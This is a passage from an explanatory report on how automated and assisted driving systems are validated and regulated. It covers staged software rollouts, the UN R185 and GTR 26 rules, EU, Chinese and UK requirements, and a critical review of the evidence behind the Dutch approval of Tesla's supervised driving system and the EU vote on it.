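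For the example car, the event might be a person stepping out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead. On a dry street the car can stop within 10 metres from 30 km/h, but it needs 23 metres from 50 km/h. Suppose the maker tolerates one collision of this kind per 10 million kilometres driven past parked vans. At first nobody knows how often people step out this close, so the car passes vans at 30 km/h and counts the cases. After 3 million kilometres without a case, the upper limit on the rate is one per million kilometres, which is still too high. After 30 million without a case, the limit is one per 10 million, and the maker can allow 50 km/h. If people step out more often than that, the maker can learn this without a collision and keep the lower speed.

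Releasing an update in stages also limits the damage if the update is bad. Suppose a fleet with Waymo's mileage and injury-crash rate installs new software on a tenth of its cars. In two weeks these cars drive about 780,000 miles, and at the old rate they would have 0.5 injury crashes. If the update raised the rate tenfold, they would have about five, enough to raise an alarm. If every car had received the update, the fleet would have had 52. But a doubling of the rate would go unnoticed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the company would need about 13 million miles on the new version, which would take a tenth of the fleet eight months. The company therefore needs a faster signal than injuries, such as hard braking or violations of the safety envelope, and evidence that this signal rises before injuries do.

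What the maker can carry forward from one stage to the next depends on what has changed:

| Evidence for the example car | New city, same software | New software, same city |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distances | Keep, if streets are no steeper or more slippery | Keep, if the brake control is unchanged |
| How often fog occurs or people step out | Measure again | Keep, unless people react differently to the car |
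| Detector failures in each situation | Keep, after checking for unfamiliar scenes, and reweight for the new city | Measure again |
| Injury crashes per kilometre | Use with a low weight | Use with a weight that fits the change |

Gyllenhammar and colleagues similarly want the maker to map its models to the current ODD, use operational data to confirm or reject them, and reevaluate them whenever the ODD changes.

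The maker also has to count failures the same way throughout. US rules for reporting crashes of automated vehicles changed in June 2025 and now exclude many minor crashes, so a drop in reported crashes after that date may be due to the rule change rather than better driving.

Finally, the maker has to be able to shrink the envelope again. If the example car passes vans at 50 km/h and two people step out within the next million kilometres, the maker should return to 30 km/h at once and investigate afterwards. This is easier if the maker wrote the threshold into the safety case before release, when nobody yet had a service to protect.

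## What regulators ask for and how they have judged real vehicles

In the European Union, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them later. A laboratory can test a headlamp against a fixed limit, but no such limit exists for a whole driving system, so the newest rules ask the manufacturer to describe the conditions of use and argue that the vehicle is safe in them.

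### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules approved two closely related texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals under an agreement from 1958. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a separate agreement from 1998, which the United States has also joined. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft GTR, describes what the manufacturer has to provide:

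| Requirement | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|
| ODD description | State the limits of place, road, speed limit, weather, light and surrounding traffic |
| Safety case | Argue from evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk |
| Safety management system | Run safety processes from development to operation and have them audited |
| Tests | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the simulation is credible |
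| Monitoring in service | Investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authority |
| Data storage | Record safety-related data in a standard format |

The performance requirements contain no numbers. One states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that the system has to drive at least as well as a competent human. The maker of the example car allows 5 failures in 100,000 encounters with pedestrians on wet nights. Neither text is enough to determine whether that rate is acceptable, so the maker has to justify it and the authority has to assess the justification.

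This was a deliberate choice. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass marks. The same rules can then cover both a parking shuttle and a robotaxi, but two authorities may disagree about the same safety case.

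A guidance document should reduce such disagreements, but the forum will not vote on it before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). One proposed correction, WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), points out that an ODD does not define how people behave in traffic. If the example car moved to a city with the same roads and weather but bolder pedestrians, it would have more dangerous encounters even though its ODD had not changed.

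Governments have already found gaps in the rules. In October 2026, Britain listed requirements that R185 sets without giving a method to assess them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway pointed out that the text doesn't clearly define when a handover to the driver begins. They want the system to reduce its control gradually, take back control if the car becomes unsafe, and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver isn't ready in time.

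### When the rules apply, and what other countries require

Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to R185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, R185 takes effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or chosen not to apply it yet. That is later than the date UN News expected for the new rules, about a month after the vote. GTR 26 has no effect on manufacturers until a country writes it into national law.

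| Rules | Vehicles | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN R185 | Automated cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers | In force from about 30 January 2027, unless too many countries object |
| UN GTR 26 | Automated passenger and goods vehicles | Each country decides |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Cars, buses and lorries at levels 3 and 4 | New types from 1 July 2027, all types from 1 July 2028 |
| EU 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in a set area, on a set route or in a car park | In force since 2022, amended since |
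| United States | – | No federal regulation specific to automated driving; voluntary guidance in preparation |

China's representative said the country's standard was based on the UN draft but had more detailed provisions. Its rules for the minimal risk manoeuvre, for example, are each specific enough for a tester to check. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a level 3 car whose driver fails to take over must be able to change lanes and should stop at the roadside. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the car has been restarted. China also has a standard for describing the conditions of use, GB/T 45312-2025.

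*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has the most useful definition of acceptable risk. Under it, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. So, as in BMW's method, a manufacturer can't pass by comparing a car that drives only in good weather with people who drive in all weather.

The regulation also requires the maker to explain what the vehicle does when conditions exceed the ODD, and to analyse hazards that include missed detections, fog and low sun. The maker must list the acceptance criteria, but the definition sets no minimum sample size for the comparison.

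Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a stricter standard than being safer than the average driver. It is also harder to measure, because crash statistics do not record which drivers were careful.

The United States supported the UN texts but is unlikely to adopt them. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the US will not turn the UN text into regulation. NHTSA sought public comment on the draft. In July 2026 it began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance, and it will accept them until July 2027. The guidance's planned chapters include safety cases and safety management systems. The international carmakers' association OICA welcomed the UN texts, partly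 because they bridge different certification systems.

### What the rules say about learned components

GTR 26 prescribes no particular technology, and R185 seems to have no special requirements for learned components. In October 2026, Japan proposed identifying the problems that end-to-end systems raise before considering whether those systems need specific provisions. It listed three difficulties: seeing how such a system decides, reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident.

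One working paper in the UN discussions treats a retrained system as a new version that the maker must validate again and the authority must assess again. The Netherlands has instead proposed an "AI management system", under which authorities would audit how a company handles data, model development and changes. It wants to avoid both AI tests for each product and a new approval for each model update.

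The Dutch idea would save a great deal of work, and an audit could reveal that a company never checks its training labels. But an audit can't show whether an updated detector still finds people under umbrellas. If authorities stop approving each update, they should at least see the results of a fixed set of tests on each new version.

Britain and its vehicle approval agency have also considered letting a supplier get approval for a driving system separately from the car, so that several carmakers could use it without repeating the whole assessment. They acknowledge in their paper that the requirements are difficult to split and that suppliers may withhold information. The example detector's requirement depended on the radar and the brakes, so an approval for the driving system would have to list the assumptions made about the car.

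### Driver assistance under UN Regulation No. 171

For driver assistance, Europe uses UN Regulation No. 171 (R171). The manufacturer must define the system's boundaries, the measurable limits within which it is designed to assist. The system must also check that the driver is paying attention and ask for hands on the wheel or eyes on the road when necessary.

Tesla considers these requirements too strict for its supervised system, which plans the car's movements with a neural network. Antonio Avenoso, head of the road safety organisation European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), thinks they are too loose. In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* (2026), he argues that R171 effectively removed many of the limits on assisted driving without better monitoring to match.

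EU law has an exemption for technology that does not fit existing rules. Under Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, the manufacturer has to explain why its system is incompatible with them. It also has to show, with test results, that the system is at least as safe as the requirements it wants to avoid. Tesla's *Article 39*, a public summary of its evidence, lists five exemptions from R171:

| Exemption | Tesla's evidence | Weakness |
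|---|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres itself, without asking for hands on the wheel, on motorways | 99% fewer minor collisions during lane changes than in hand-driven Teslas | North American data, not adjusted for weather or traffic |
| The same on other roads | 95% fewer | The same |
| Start manoeuvres even if the driver seems inattentive | Attention warning in the previous seven seconds in only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes | Still 12.8 million lane changes, and the monitor may miss inattentive drivers |
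| Corner harder than R171 allows | 55–75% fewer hard-cornering events than human drivers | Human driving is a different baseline from the limit in R171 |
| Exceed the detected speed limit to suit the traffic | No faster than typical surrounding traffic in 98% of 680 samples | The surrounding traffic may be speeding too |

According to *ADAS L2 developments*, slides from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), an end-to-end system may not meet all of R171 because engineers sometimes can't hold it to specific limits in practice and tests of it are hard to repeat exactly.

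The second reason is sound. The first is true of the network but not necessarily of the car, because a simple checker can cap speed and cornering whatever the network outputs. A cap may make the car drive awkwardly in some situations, which can justify an exemption. But the maker should then argue that the limit itself does harm, not that a learned system can't stay within it.

### The Dutch approval

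RDW approved the system, then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), on 10 April 2026. The approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be able to take over immediately. RDW emphasised that the car is not self-driving. If the driver is repeatedly inattentive, the system gives warnings and eventually becomes unavailable for a time.

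RDW defended its decision in June in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It had spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather, and carried out over 1,000 test runs of its own. It had also checked how Tesla collected its data, and its experts had reviewed Tesla's statistics. These checks are good reasons to trust the decision more than a manufacturer's own report. But RDW says it can't always share details because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information, so outsiders can't see which conditions it tested or how the system performed in each.

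RDW also weakened its main claim, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe" in June, which is closer to the legal test. Both times, it credited the strict monitoring of the driver.

By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents", according to RDW. The value of this figure depends on what counts as relevant, which RDW's explanation does not define. In Tesla's data, hand-driven European Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, have about 0.28 major collisions per million miles, or about four in 24 million kilometres. If "relevant" covers every major collision, regardless of fault, a system only as safe as those drivers would have had little more than a 1% chance of having none over that distance. The two figures can't be compared if the term covers only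 crashes that RDW blames on the software.

### What Tesla's public evidence supports

Tesla published much more data than most manufacturers, including event counts and mileage for each type of road. In the largest study, which covers collisions in North America in 2025, cars with the system switched on had 40–69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road.

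Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust these figures for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers choose when to use the system and may turn it off in heavy rain. The study can therefore support a claim about how people use the system overall, but can't define an operating envelope. Tesla warns in its user manual that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance, but the fleet figures don't show by how much.

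The result also depends on which human drivers Tesla uses for comparison. The North American figures show no advantage over hand-driven Teslas in Europe on motorways, and no clear advantage on local access roads. This comparison puts the system at a disadvantage because European roads are safer to begin with. RDW also says that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. If so, North American crash statistics are weak evidence for approving the European version, and NHTSA's investigation of the system in poor visibility is weak evidence against it.

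The European tests are more relevant but much smaller. Tesla reports 993,940 miles with the system on and no collisions due to its performance. Over the same distance and mix of roads, ordinary drivers driving Teslas by hand would be expected to have about 0.25 major collisions, which gives them a 78% chance of having none. Tesla's trained operators also drove almost two million miles by hand in Europe without a collision, so the lack of collisions with the system on may be due more to the drivers than to the software.

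The European results did not favour the system on one measure, the rate of automatic emergency braking on local access roads, which was 683 activations per million miles with the system on and 654 in hand-driven cars. There were only 37 activations with the system on, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. But the car is closest to homes and people on foot on these streets, so the maker would need more data there before claiming an improvement.

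Tesla also drove six difficult city routes a total of 611 times and scored each junction, crossing or other road feature as a separate test. The system passed more than 99% of 233,021 tests, and Tesla reports no safety-critical events. A test counted as a failure if the safety driver had to intervene to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation. The system failed 2,267 tests in about 23,000 kilometres, or about one every 10 kilometres. There may have been fewer interventions than failures, because one intervention at a junction could count against both the junction and its traffic light.

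At traffic lights, the system failed 846 of 34,024 tests, or 2.5%. Tesla calculated its confidence intervals as if all the tests were independent, but its cars drove the Barcelona route 184 times and so met the same traffic lights repeatedly. The intervals therefore understate the uncertainty about how the system would perform on other streets.

These results are respectable for driver assistance on routes that Tesla chose for their difficulty, but they show that the system still needs a driver who intervenes promptly. The safety case therefore depends critically on evidence of how well ordinary customers supervise the car after months of uneventful driving, and tests with Tesla's trained drivers can't provide it.

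### From the Netherlands to a European vote

Under Article 39, other countries can recognise the Dutch approval while the EU decides. Lithuania did so first, followed by Estonia. The Star's *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that Greece announced plans to authorise the system and that a Greek regulator cited American data as showing a very significant drop in accidents. Finland chose to examine the system's safety in Finnish conditions first (Traficom, 2026).

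ETSC asked governments to wait. In a letter to transport ministers, it argued that RDW's claim of a positive contribution to safety holds only if the system adds something to the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires and creates no new risks. ETSC saw no public evidence on either point. It also objected that a driver could set the system to exceed the speed limit, and that US authorities were investigating the system, including for running red lights.

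The most fundamental objection in ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* is that people supervise a system less well as it becomes more capable, and that monitoring can reduce this problem but not remove it. A camera can check that a driver's eyes point at the road, but it is much harder to check that the driver has noticed a cyclist. Tesla replies that its lower collision rates reflect the combined effect of software, monitoring, warnings and driver education. That combined effect is the right thing to measure, but the evidence comes mostly from North America, with a different version of the software.

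France and Germany also pressed for changes, and Tesla made several. It replaced the name Full Self-Driving, which critics considered misleading, with Tesla Assisted Driving. It also tightened driver monitoring and cut the margin by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that this margin resets to zero whenever the car starts, and that drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h.

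The smaller speed margin makes a large difference in a city. With the example car's assumptions for a wet street (half a second to react and braking at 4 m/s²), the stopping distances are:

| Speed where the limit is 50 km/h | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 31 m |
| 55 km/h (10% over) | 37 m |
| 75 km/h (50% over) | 65 m |

A human who has to notice the problem first would need more than half a second, which makes the difference larger. The change also shows that a manufacturer can set a firm limit on a learned driving system when regulators insist on one.

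The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. Jakobi reports that, according to a Commission letter, everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary before approval across the EU, but he does not specify them. The Commission scheduled the committee meeting for 15 December, with a possible vote on the agenda for the first time.

Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Jakobi counts twelve countries that had recognised the Dutch approval by early December, most recently Italy. Most of the supporting countries were small, so the population threshold was harder to reach. On 4 December, France announced that it would vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). France had earlier said that it would oppose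 the system in its original form, and then announced its own tests. It has now asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. A rejection would end the existing national approvals, after six months according to Jakobi.

### Does approval leave the real test to the road?

Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that European approval never resolves the uncertainty about automated vehicles. Eriksson examines EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers vehicles without a supervising driver, so the argument does not directly concern Tesla's approval.

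The sociologist Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why outsiders can't understand an algorithm: companies keep it secret, most people lack the technical knowledge, and machine learning is hard to interpret even for experts. Eriksson adds a fourth reason for vehicles. Some behaviour emerges only when the car interacts with an open environment, so no laboratory inspection can reveal it.

According to Eriksson, the regulation addresses this in three ways. It uses the ODD to limit where the vehicle drives, tests the whole vehicle's behaviour in scenarios instead of examining how components work, and moves much of the testing to the road and to surveillance after sale. The public then become subjects in an experiment with no clear end, while regulators and makers keep adjusting the rules and the technology.

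Much of this is correct. No manufacturer can drive enough test miles to settle every claim before release, so some uncertainty will remain when the vehicle goes on sale. We also license new human drivers after a short test, without being certain they are safe, but a flaw in a learned component can cause the same mistake in thousands of cars.

Testing the whole vehicle is also easier to defend than Eriksson's description may suggest, because sound parts can still make an unsafe car and an end-to-end network may have few separate parts to examine. Besides using scenarios, the regulation requires the maker to document the main components, safety concept, acceptance criteria and validation methods, and the authority to assess them.

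The criticism is stronger about who sees the evidence and who decides when to stop. People crossing the street haven't agreed to take part, and they can't read the safety case. Regulators could answer much of this by publishing results for each condition in the ODD and setting in advance the limit at which the maker must restrict or withdraw the vehicle.

Choosing that limit is difficult because serious crashes are too rare to give an early warning. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission has tested other warning signs on recordings that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best of those reported was the distance to the vehicle ahead. It scored 0.883, meaning that it rated a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time. This measure is useful for comparing two software versions over many kilometres, but it would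 be a poor basis for judging single trips because most alarms would be false.

The Tesla approval has some of these safeguards. RDW increased mandatory reporting from yearly to monthly and says it may investigate further or impose measures on Tesla, but its explanation gives no numerical threshold for either. ETSC wants independent investigators to examine crashes involving such systems and publish their findings, as happens in aviation, because a software fault in one car is present in every car running the same software.
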